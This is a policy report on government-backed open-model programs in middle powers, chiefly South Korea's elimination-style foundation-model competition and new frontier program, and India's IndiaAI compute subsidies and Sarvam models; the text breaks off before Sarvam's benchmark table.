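# National open-model programs in South Korea, India, Japan and other middle powers

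## What a national open-model program is

In a national open-model program, a government supports large AI models that companies, universities or public laboratories build inside the country and publish for anyone to download. South Korea, India and Japan each run one. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) identified government-backed model projects in Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. All the projects had published their models or planned to.

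Governments usually classify such programs as "sovereign AI". Chavez defines the term as a policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines it more loosely, as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. A country could have that ability while running someone else's model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) lists building models at home as one strategy, alongside pooling resources with other states, controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain and adopting AI faster. Building at home is now more urgent partly because the US government directed the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to its strongest models, though it later lifted the restriction.

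### Models, weights and training

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers build chatbots, coding assistants and translation services on such models. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release such models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and change it.

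Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text (often images and sound too) through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. This stage needs much less computing power but a lot of human labour. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training,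 though someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

A country can skip the expensive stage, pre-training, by starting from a model that someone else has already pre-trained. Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, both with and without this shortcut. According to Chavez, the developers trained the first version from scratch, starting with newly initialised weights. For the second, they took Llama 3, which the American company Meta had pre-trained, and continued training it on regional languages. Another option is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

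Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the usual measure of how big an effort was. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and *D* the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that the model reads. The largest model in SEA-LION's first version had 7 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 980 billion tokens, which works out at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, calls a foundation model a "frontier model" once its training passes 10²⁶ operations, some 2,400 times as much.

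Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. For these models, *N* in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used for a given token, because they determine how much arithmetic each token takes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs to run. A model with 500 billion total parameters and 25 billion active ones takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 25-billion-parameter model, but it needs enough memory for all 500 billion. A headline parameter count is therefore of little use for estimating cost unless the reader knows whether it is the total or the active count.

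### Open-weight and fully open

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can see what went into it and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually incorrectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks ways of releasing a model from least to most open. The least open models are not available to the public at all, followed by those that people can reach only through an app or a paid programming interface. Next come open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. BLOOM, a multilingual model, is more open still because it was released with its weights, data and code, though with restrictions on use. The most open releases have no such restrictions. BLOOM is also an early example of state support,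 since Hugging Face and its partners trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French government. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also treats openness as a spectrum, but counts any release with published weights as open. That seems right for questions of control, because missing data and code stop outsiders from repeating the training but not from running or altering the model.

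Chavez offers some reasons why a government seeking control over AI would pay for models and then give them away. Free models spread further, along with the language and culture in them. Local firms that use an open model have a substitute if a foreign supplier changes its terms or withdraws. A state that publishes a good model also gains some influence abroad, as Spain hopes to do in Latin America.

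### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI governance call most of the states with such programs "middle powers". International-relations scholars have never agreed on what the term means, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out, and writers on AI don't fully agree either. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, means "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". Chatham House means countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI develops. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. A forum post, *Middle powers in AI governance*, uses a much narrower definition that excludes the superpowers and the other members of the G7 and BRICS, which rules out Japan, India and Canada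 but not South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues start from Leicht's usage but object to sorting countries by wealth, because that leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding rules for AI providers. They define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the strongest models, but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy models. Without a frontier developer, the state cannot regulate a model at the point of creation. This definition suits national programs best because it distinguishes countries that have some model developers from those that have the leading ones.

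Schwab and colleagues count a state as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model at or above the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to published outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold, so both countries stay in the sample as boundary cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* also calls Canada a middle power, but one large training run at Cohere could end that status under this test. Another weakness of the test is that its threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving, so a country might cross it and still be well behind the best models of the day.

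### What governments give

State support comes as chips, data, grants, equity or procurement, and most programs mix them.

Chips are the most direct help, because few domestic developers can afford a large training run. A government may buy a supercomputer or pay private data centres to rent out their machines cheaply. In 2024 Chavez described an Indian plan for a pool of 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most models) and a Japanese upgrade of a public AI computing facility near Tokyo with, by his estimate, about 3,000 GPUs. Those figures are out of date, but governments still use both methods. Data costs a government less, because the government already holds archives and official documents in the national language. Taiwan adapted Meta's Llama models with government and media texts for its TAIDE project, and Sweden's GPT-SW3 drew on a public collection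 of Swedish literature.

Grants pay for development outright and vary widely in size. Singapore launched SEA-LION with roughly $52 million, while the only disclosed Swedish government money for GPT-SW3 was about $560,000. With equity, the state buys part of the company, which can give it a say that a grant usually does not. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in autumn 2026. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* quotes the country's AI minister as saying that the stake gives the government "a seat at the table".

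In procurement, the state becomes a customer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy from one another's suppliers. This would give builders anchor customers, revenue to borrow against, and data from real operations. Such commitments are still mostly a proposal.

South Korea supplies chips and data to consortia that compete for them, India mainly subsidises access to chips, and Japan relies on grants and public computing power.

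### The argument about control

Much discussion of how to limit dangerous AI assumes that the United States and China will decide the matter. As Leicht describes the reasoning in *The Awareness Gap*, these two countries have far more computing power, talent and state capacity than any other, so getting their policies right seems to mean getting the whole international order right. He doubts this because other advanced economies misjudge how fast AI is moving and may not play the part expected of them. National open-model programs suggest a different reason for doubt, which rests on four premises.

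1. Several states outside the United States and China fund builders able to train their own foundation models.
2. These models are close enough to the frontier to matter for severe risks.
3. The builders release them in ways that nobody can undo.
4. A US–China agreement could not bind these builders without their governments' consent.

Therefore limits on near-frontier AI need many parties.

Each premise depends on a term that people use loosely. In the first premise, "their own" has to mean more than a foreign model with a local name. If a builder can only adapt models that Meta or a Chinese company has pre-trained, limits on those companies would eventually limit the builder too.

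The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and a near-frontier model trails it by a limited margin on some named measure. The severe risks in question include help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Both statements rest on measurements from 2025. They describe the best open-weight models from any country, with Chinese developers prominent among the suppliers, so neither gives the margin for a Korean, Indian or Japanese model.

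The claim about release is the least controversial of the four for open weights. Tse and colleagues write that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. They wrote their framework at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, together with Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models, so the argument does not come from a closed-model competitor. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will put off casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. The developer also cannot make downstream users install a repaired version. The claim covers only models whose builders publish the weights, and a program can change its mind about the next model.

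Consent is the hardest notion to define. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a party whose agreement is needed for an arrangement to start or to last. Many governments would be useful to have in an AI agreement without being veto players. The fourth premise is that Seoul, New Delhi or Tokyo could make a US–China deal fail by staying out of it. That would be false if Washington or Beijing could stop the builders some other way, for instance by withholding chips.

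The argument works only if both premises are true of the same builders. A state that funds models far behind the frontier satisfies the first premise but not the second, so it doesn't add to the number of parties that a limit needs. The argument also assumes that an incomplete limit is not worth much. A rule that covers most factories prevents most of the harm from an ordinary product, but a single release of open weights supplies the whole world, so one capable builder outside the agreement might be enough to undermine the limit.

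The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 21 September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers. Canada had signed by then, but South Korea, India and Japan had not.

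## South Korea's national model competition

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) launched the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, a competition in which consortia build large models from scratch using state-funded chips and data. Roughly every six months the ministry scores the results and eliminates one team. It planned to go from five teams to two by the end of 2026 and to support those two through 2027. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the goal as a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and operate without depending on a foreign lab.

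The ministry also set a target for the final models of at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. According to ZDNet Korea's 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the comparison is with models from the preceding six months, so the target moves. A team can improve a lot during a round and still finish further from the target than it started. The ministry itself says the gap to the best models widened in 2026.

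### Fifteen bidders, five teams

Fifteen consortia applied, and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose five: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company), NC AI (the AI arm of a games group) and the startup Upstage. It did not select Kakao, KT, Konan Technology, the science university KAIST or a small startup called Motif Technologies. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry judged the bidders on technical ability, objectives, strategy and expected impact. The ministry liked the winners' plans to build their models from scratch and to let other companies use them commercially, so openness helped bidders from the start.

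GPUs were the main form of help. The ministry offered Upstage, NC AI and LG each either 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 of the older H100s. Its August 2025 plan gave SK Telecom and Naver none that year because they were leasing GPUs to the government for the project, but made them eligible from the second half of 2026.

The ministry budgeted 44 billion won (about $33 million) for data: 10 billion for a joint purchase, 20 billion for broadcast video and 2.8 billion for each of the five teams to build its own datasets. Kan and colleagues put the spending higher, at about $45 million, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video. The ministry also offered to pay for researchers whom the teams recruited abroad, which Kan and colleagues put at up to about $1.4 million a company. Only Upstage requested this funding.

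The chip allotment grew as teams were eliminated. The ministry put its support at 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and promised each remaining team about 1,000 in the second. The Seoul Shinmun article *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (유, 2026) quotes a ministry official's estimate that renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion for three teams. That is roughly 9,000 won (a little under $7) per GPU per hour. Kan and colleagues put the whole project's budget at about $350 million, which they call a "rounding error" compared with what American labs spend.

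### Scoring and the first round

Teams can earn up to 100 points: 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user testing. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the details for the second round.

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depend on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the AI testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several hard benchmarks. The other 15 depend on tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body, which cover mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean language and instruction following.

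Ten outside experts (five academics, three people from industry and two from research institutes) score the teams. They give up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact and contribution. They also check that each model meets a minimum standard of independence. Among the users, 49 heads of AI startups award up to 15 points and a panel of members of the public awards up to 10. The public panel was new in the second round. The ministry drew 200 people at random within quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part.

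The first round ended in January 2026. Kan and colleagues say that it used the same 40/35/25 split and that NC AI came last. That should have left four teams, but the ministry also disqualified Naver for using components of a Chinese model. It then held an unplanned contest for the fourth place, and Motif, which had lost in August 2025, won it in February. Some in the industry thought this second chance was unfair to the teams that had stayed within the original rules. The ministry published only the top team and top score for each part of the first round, so outsiders cannot reconstruct that round's ranking, though they can for the second round.

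### How the top benchmark scorer went out

Motif was much smaller than its competitors LG and SK Telecom. It had split off from Moreh, a Korean AI software company, in February 2025 and had fewer than 30 staff and about $17 million from investors. In June 2025 it released its first pre-trained model, which had 2.6 billion parameters. About a year later it had Motif 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion total and 13.2 billion active parameters. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 had 750 billion total parameters and SK Telecom's A.X K2 had 688 billion. All four teams published their models in July 2026.

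On the Artificial Analysis index Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage's Solar Open 2 with 37, A.X K2 with 35 and K-EXAONE 2.0 with 31. On 18 August the ministry announced that the other three would go on and Motif would not. At first it gave only averages and gaps, then the best score in each category. On 27 August, after Motif had asked for full disclosure and the other teams had agreed, it released everything. Newspim's 송, in *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어*, lists the scores:

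| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmarks (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Startup heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

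Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance. It led LG by 4.0 points after the benchmarks, scoring 4.1 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.1 lower on the NIA tests. But the experts scored it 2.4 points lower than LG, the startup heads 2.9 lower and the public 1.9 lower.

User scores kept LG in the competition. On benchmark and expert scores alone, LG would have been eliminated with 50.1 points, behind Upstage (51.8), Motif (51.7) and SK Telecom (51.5). Both user panels helped LG, which would still have finished ahead of Motif without the startup heads' scores (by 0.3 points) or without the public's (by 1.3).

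The conversion of the index into points also mattered. The published marks are consistent with dividing the index score by four, which turns Motif's 47.4 into 11.9. Even the world's best models then scored only a little above 60 on the index, so nobody could get near 25 points. Dividing by four shrank a 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4. Motif complained that the conversion failed to reflect the real gaps between the models, according to *공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모… 과기정통부, 모티프 이의제기에 세부점수 공개* (곽, 2026).

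That complaint has some merit. If the ministry had given the best model on the index the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have totaled 78.9 and LG 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated. But this rescales only the component that Motif won. If the same rule is applied to all five components, LG stays ahead by 90.3 to 89.7. The result was therefore sensitive to a technical choice that few people would have noticed beforehand. The scores are weak evidence that Motif had the worst model of the four, and they are not evidence of bad faith.

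### The ministry's reasons and the objections

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif for achieving its results with such a small team and said that its elimination seemed to result from a relatively low usability score. Yet The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) also reports that he said the user evaluation did not determine the outcome, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the full scores.

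The ministry's case against Motif concerned the use of its model, not its independence. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) credits Motif with developing its own architecture and its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. But Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said that the project also assesses teams on their plans for real services. The other teams had more to show on this criterion. Upstage was connecting its model to the web portal Daum and running it on Korean-made chips from FuriosaAI. SK Telecom already had its models in large commercial services, and LG had a plan for working with international organisations.

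The index also has technical limits that make it unreliable on its own. A model's score can change considerably depending on which benchmarks the index combines, and the index measures little of how well a model works in Korean. The NIA tests were meant to correct for that. Motif came last on them, but only 0.7 points behind the top team, so the tests barely distinguished the teams.

The ministry's best procedural defence is that it settled the criteria with the teams in advance. According to the ministry, there were several rounds of consultation and no team objected to the final version (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). Motif therefore objected to rules it had apparently accepted while it still had a chance of winning.

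Kan and colleagues are much harsher than Motif itself. They accept that a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, so Motif 3 may not have deserved first place, but they find last place "baffling". They complain that nobody outside the process knows what tasks the users tried or what they were looking for. The users also knew whose model they were testing, which could have helped the better-known companies. This last concern is plausible because the user panels supplied the decisive points, and LG and SK Telecom are among the best-known companies in Korea. It explains Upstage's result less well, since Upstage is also a startup and did nearly as well with both panels.

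Some of the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", seem to favour big companies almost by definition. Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried foreign investors might move Motif's technology abroad. This is hearsay, and the worry would be strange because entrants have to publish their technology anyway.

Rival teams complained to ZDNet Korea that Motif had attacked the evaluation while leaving questions about its own model unanswered (장, 김 and 이, 2026, *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*).

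Motif at first accepted the result graciously and thanked the government for giving a new startup a chance. Nine days later it lodged an objection, but said it would not take part in the third round whatever happened. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) interprets the reversal partly as a business decision, since Motif still had a model to sell. On 10 September the state agency handling the appeal told Motif it had dismissed the objection. The ministry was to explain the reasons later, according to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026).

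Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, had partly conceded the critics' point on the day the scores came out. He questioned whether an evaluation method designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

Motif lost its public GPUs, but it kept its staff, its methods and a model that anyone can download. Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. A government that supplies a developer's chips can attach conditions to them, but it gives up that influence when it eliminates the developer from the competition. Korean developers could therefore still matter for an agreement on AI after they are eliminated.

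### Why the government added a frontier program

While Motif was appealing, the government had already concluded that the tournament was too small. Ryu traced the change to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model and, in his view, competition over advanced AI entered a different phase. In May and June the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed much larger investment. Their industry would receive the money, but the benchmark results also supported their advice. In August Motif 3's index score of 47 was about three-quarters of the world's best score, and Money Today put the 95% target at above 57.

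Bae first floated a frontier program in July, at more than 3.5 trillion won. The September budget proposal raised this to 4.7 trillion, about $3.5 billion, or ten times Kan and colleagues' estimate for the tournament. In his account of the proposal, 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, itemises the money:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation or similar
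- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data
- 25 billion won for a scheme to develop generative-AI talent

The chip budget comes to 385 million won (nearly $290,000) per GPU, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and running costs. The data order is about as large as the corpus for the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION.

Ryu said the choice was between giving several competing companies more GPUs and putting all the resources behind one effort. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* reports his claim that the companies in the tournament said they could not compete at the frontier without something like the new program.

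The government plans to invest the 4.7 trillion won as equity in whatever company or joint venture builds the model, and private investors have to put in a matching amount. Ryu argues that equity lets the public share in the returns. The money would come from a new Future Response Fund, which can lend and invest as well as make grants. The government was still preparing legislation for the fund in October. Several developers could form a jointly owned special purpose company to build the model, but single firms and ordinary consortia can apply too, including those that never took part in the tournament.

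The performance target for the new model is less clear. Ryu said that matching America's richest companies was unrealistic, but that about 5 trillion won of public money and an equal amount of private money might produce something close to the leading Chinese open models. The ministry was working with experts on a specific goal to replace the 95% standard, which he called vague. President Lee Jae Myung was more ambitious a month later. The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026) reported that in his budget speech to parliament on 2 November, he spoke of "world-leading performance" and called the model a national strategic asset. Ryu's estimate is more believable, given the sums involved.

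### Doubts about running two tracks

In late September, reports said that the ministry was reconsidering the final round, and for a few days it looked as though the frontier program might replace the tournament. 조 and 민 (2026), in *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까*, quote an official who compared the change to a relay race, with the project handing over to the frontier program once it had its two finalists. Bae wrote on Facebook that the project would continue alongside the frontier program, and on 2 October Ryu confirmed that both would go ahead. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticized the explanation that AI had advanced faster than expected. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had also been advancing when the government designed the project, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

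Ryu responded to this sort of criticism by saying that nobody could have predicted 2026. He said that a year earlier Korea was badly short of GPUs and few of its companies were trying to build their own models, and that the competition had helped a Korean model reach third place, after the United States and China, in Artificial Analysis's rankings by country. This defense seems fair, though limited. Motif 3 is good evidence that a capable small team can produce results quickly with public chips, even if the ministry then stopped supplying them.

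Overlap is a harder problem. The older project already aimed at 95% of frontier performance, so its purpose is unclear once there is a separate frontier program. Bae says the frontier model will deal with cybersecurity threats and problems that people could not previously solve, while industry needs specialised models that are cheap, fast and secure. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts this division will last, arguing that companies and public bodies will use the frontier model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University thinks smaller models have uses of their own, but he wants the government to state what the frontier program should achieve and by when. He would also upgrade existing models before starting another from scratch, and he warns against paying twice for the same data.

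The government is also creating some demand for ordinary domestic models. Its 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won to offer everyone in the country chatbots and agents built on these models. In August it chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service. Kakao and KT had both failed to get into the competition a year before.

Funding is also unclear. The government promised each of the two finalists 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, and Ryu said that this promise stands. But the large chip budget belongs to the frontier program, and the ministry told Korea JoongAng Daily that it had allocated no separate GPU budget to the older project. Rep. Kim Sun-min, who sits on parliament's science committee, complained that the government talks about two programs but sent parliament a plan that combines them. The teams had little legal ground to object, since the original application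 guidelines allowed the government to adjust or suspend its support.

The ministry planned to open applications for the frontier program in December, two months before the tournament's final evaluation. An expert who had served on the tournament panel told ZDNet Korea that this was bound to confuse the companies. The ministry wants to use the final results when it picks the frontier developer, but the finalists get no automatic place. In October Ryu was still weighing whether to favour them. He said the government had to respect the expectations it had raised without letting them distort how it allocated resources.

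Industry sources also worry that a special purpose company would favour firms with capital and data centres and leave startups with a minor role. The ministry says it wants startups to be able to lead, but it will have to work to convince them after the Motif decision.

Companies eliminated from the competition were left with a reputation for weak technology, whatever their scores, and 조 and 민 report that share prices fell sharply. Ryu admitted that the competition had created a stigma, and said that the ministry had seen the risk at the start but thought fierce competition was the only way to make do with scarce resources.

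### The final round and the budget vote

The tournament will almost certainly end in February 2027, the date in both Korea JoongAng Daily and the Reuters report in The Standard. According to ZDNet Korea's October report, the third round runs to the end of January and the evaluation follows in mid-February. LG aims to finish its model in January. The Korea Times' October report on the frontier project still gives the original plan, in which the ministry chooses the two finalists by the end of 2026.

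LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four in August, despite having the largest model, and has been working to improve it. On 9 November it opened free API access to an interim version, K-EXAONE 2.5. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports LG's claim that the model improved by more than 70% across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. On AutomationBench, a test of automating office software, LG's score of 74.6 put it between two Chinese open-weight models, just behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (74.9) and three points ahead of GLM 5.3 (71.6).

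These numbers come from LG's own testing. The Newspim article *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) adds that the DeepSeek model is a light one, not the company's best, and that GLM 5.3 beat LG's model on three of the four agent benchmarks LG published. LG also cut the supported languages from ten to two and gave no Korean benchmark results. The same version scored far better than its predecessor on AutomationBench, where the score stood at 16.9, so the improvement is probably real, but such a large jump on one test may reflect what LG trained for more than general ability.

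The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry received 29.7 trillion won, nearly a quarter more than in 2026 and slightly more than the government had proposed. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent. The September proposal for the frontier program listed the same three items and almost the same total, so parliament probably left the program's funding mostly intact. The published figures are not detailed enough to prove this, because the ministry's summary of the final budget was only about two pages long, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*.

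The vote met the ministry's condition for opening applications to the frontier program. Under the October timetable, the ministry could choose both the frontier developer and the tournament's two finalists in February 2027, and work on the frontier model would start in March.

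## India's subsidised model builders

IndiaAI, a unit of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, chooses model builders from written proposals, helps them rent chips and leaves each one to build its own model. South Korea, by contrast, puts its builders through elimination rounds. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about $1.2 billion. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists the largest items as Rs 4,563 crore for computing capacity, Rs 1,971 crore for foundation models and Rs 1,943 crore for startup financing, with Rs 20 crore going to "Safe & Trusted AI".

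### A pool of rented chips

Private cloud companies supply the GPUs in the mission's pool. According to a 2025 release from NeGD, the national government's e-governance division, they bid to join a panel at discounted prices, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. The official headline price is Rs 65 (about $0.75) per GPU per hour. The pool passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025 and had passed 45,000 by June 2026. Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, said early in 2026 that it could reach 100,000 by the end of that year. The government is also setting up its own system in Delhi.

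By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Running constantly, 45,000 GPUs would use that many hours in about nine days. The total seems to exclude the foundation-model builders, because the startup Sarvam AI alone received 4,096 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

### Choosing the builders

IndiaAI published its call for proposals on 30 January 2025. It took proposals in monthly batches, first come, first served, according to its *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*. Experts judged applicants on their team, technical approach, timetable, uses for the model, scalability and finances. Applicants could build on an existing open-source model if they persuaded the experts to allow it.

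The call drew 506 proposals. The government picked Sarvam in April 2025, then Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May. In September it added eight more: BharatGen (a university consortium), Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra's Makers Lab, Avataar AI, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, Intellihealth and Shodh AI. By July 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

Support is very uneven. Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer* puts the commitment to the first twelve builders at Rs 2,194 crore (about $250 million) in GPUs and cash. BharatGen's grant accounts for Rs 1,059 crore, nearly half, and Sarvam's for Rs 247 crore. The other ten average about Rs 89 crore (about $10 million) each.

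### What the state gets in return

Under the call, support starts with grants or compute credits, which the government releases as a builder reaches milestones. The official terms add that IndiaAI "may infuse further funding" in exchange for equity, on conditions both sides accept, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. Singh said builders may sell access to their models, but the government "will retain full autonomy" to use them for public good, as Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reports.

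Sarvam is the clearest case of equity so far, though accounts of its support conflict. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government briefing, says the company received Rs 246.72 crore (about $28 million) in financial and compute support. The 2025 article *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* gives almost exactly that sum as the full cost of Sarvam's 4,096 Nvidia H100s, of which the government subsidised Rs 98.68 crore, or 40%. Who paid the other 60% is less clear. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* relayed a report that foundation-model builders, unlike other users, would get free computing. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has since said that the company got a 40% discount, which the government paid to cloud providers, not to Sarvam.

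The debentures that Sarvam gave the government in return for GPU access may explain the difference. They must eventually convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam* put the expected stake at 1–2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion, which would be worth $15–30 million. That fits the full chip bill, or the unsubsidised 60% of it (about $17 million), better than the $11 million subsidy alone. Perhaps the government advanced the unsubsidised part and took debentures for it, but the published terms don't make this clear. A 1–2% stake would give the government little say in how Sarvam runs its business.

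Sarvam's original agreement does not appear to have included publishing its models. In 2025, the company promised to open them after Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, and others asked why a model built with taxpayers' money should stay closed.

### Sarvam 30B and 105B

The minister had announced a Sarvam model with 70 billion parameters. Sarvam instead trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch and published their weights in early 2026 under the Apache licence. It had built its earlier Sarvam-M on a model by France's Mistral.

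Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion of its 105 billion. Each expert layer contains 128 experts. In the larger model, the router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token.

The larger model, Sarvam 105B, has a context length of 128,000 tokens, which is the most text it can take in at once. When a model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and these fill up a GPU's memory. Sarvam 105B compresses the stored results, while the smaller model has groups of attention units (the parts that relate one token to another) share them.

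Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The data, some of it synthetic, included code, web pages, mathematics and specialised texts, with a substantial share for the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The company did all the training in India, on chips from the mission.

For its main comparison, Sarvam chose three open-weight models from 2025 of roughly the same size. GLM-4.5-Air comes from China's Zhipu, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. These are some of the scores on Sarvam AI's model card:

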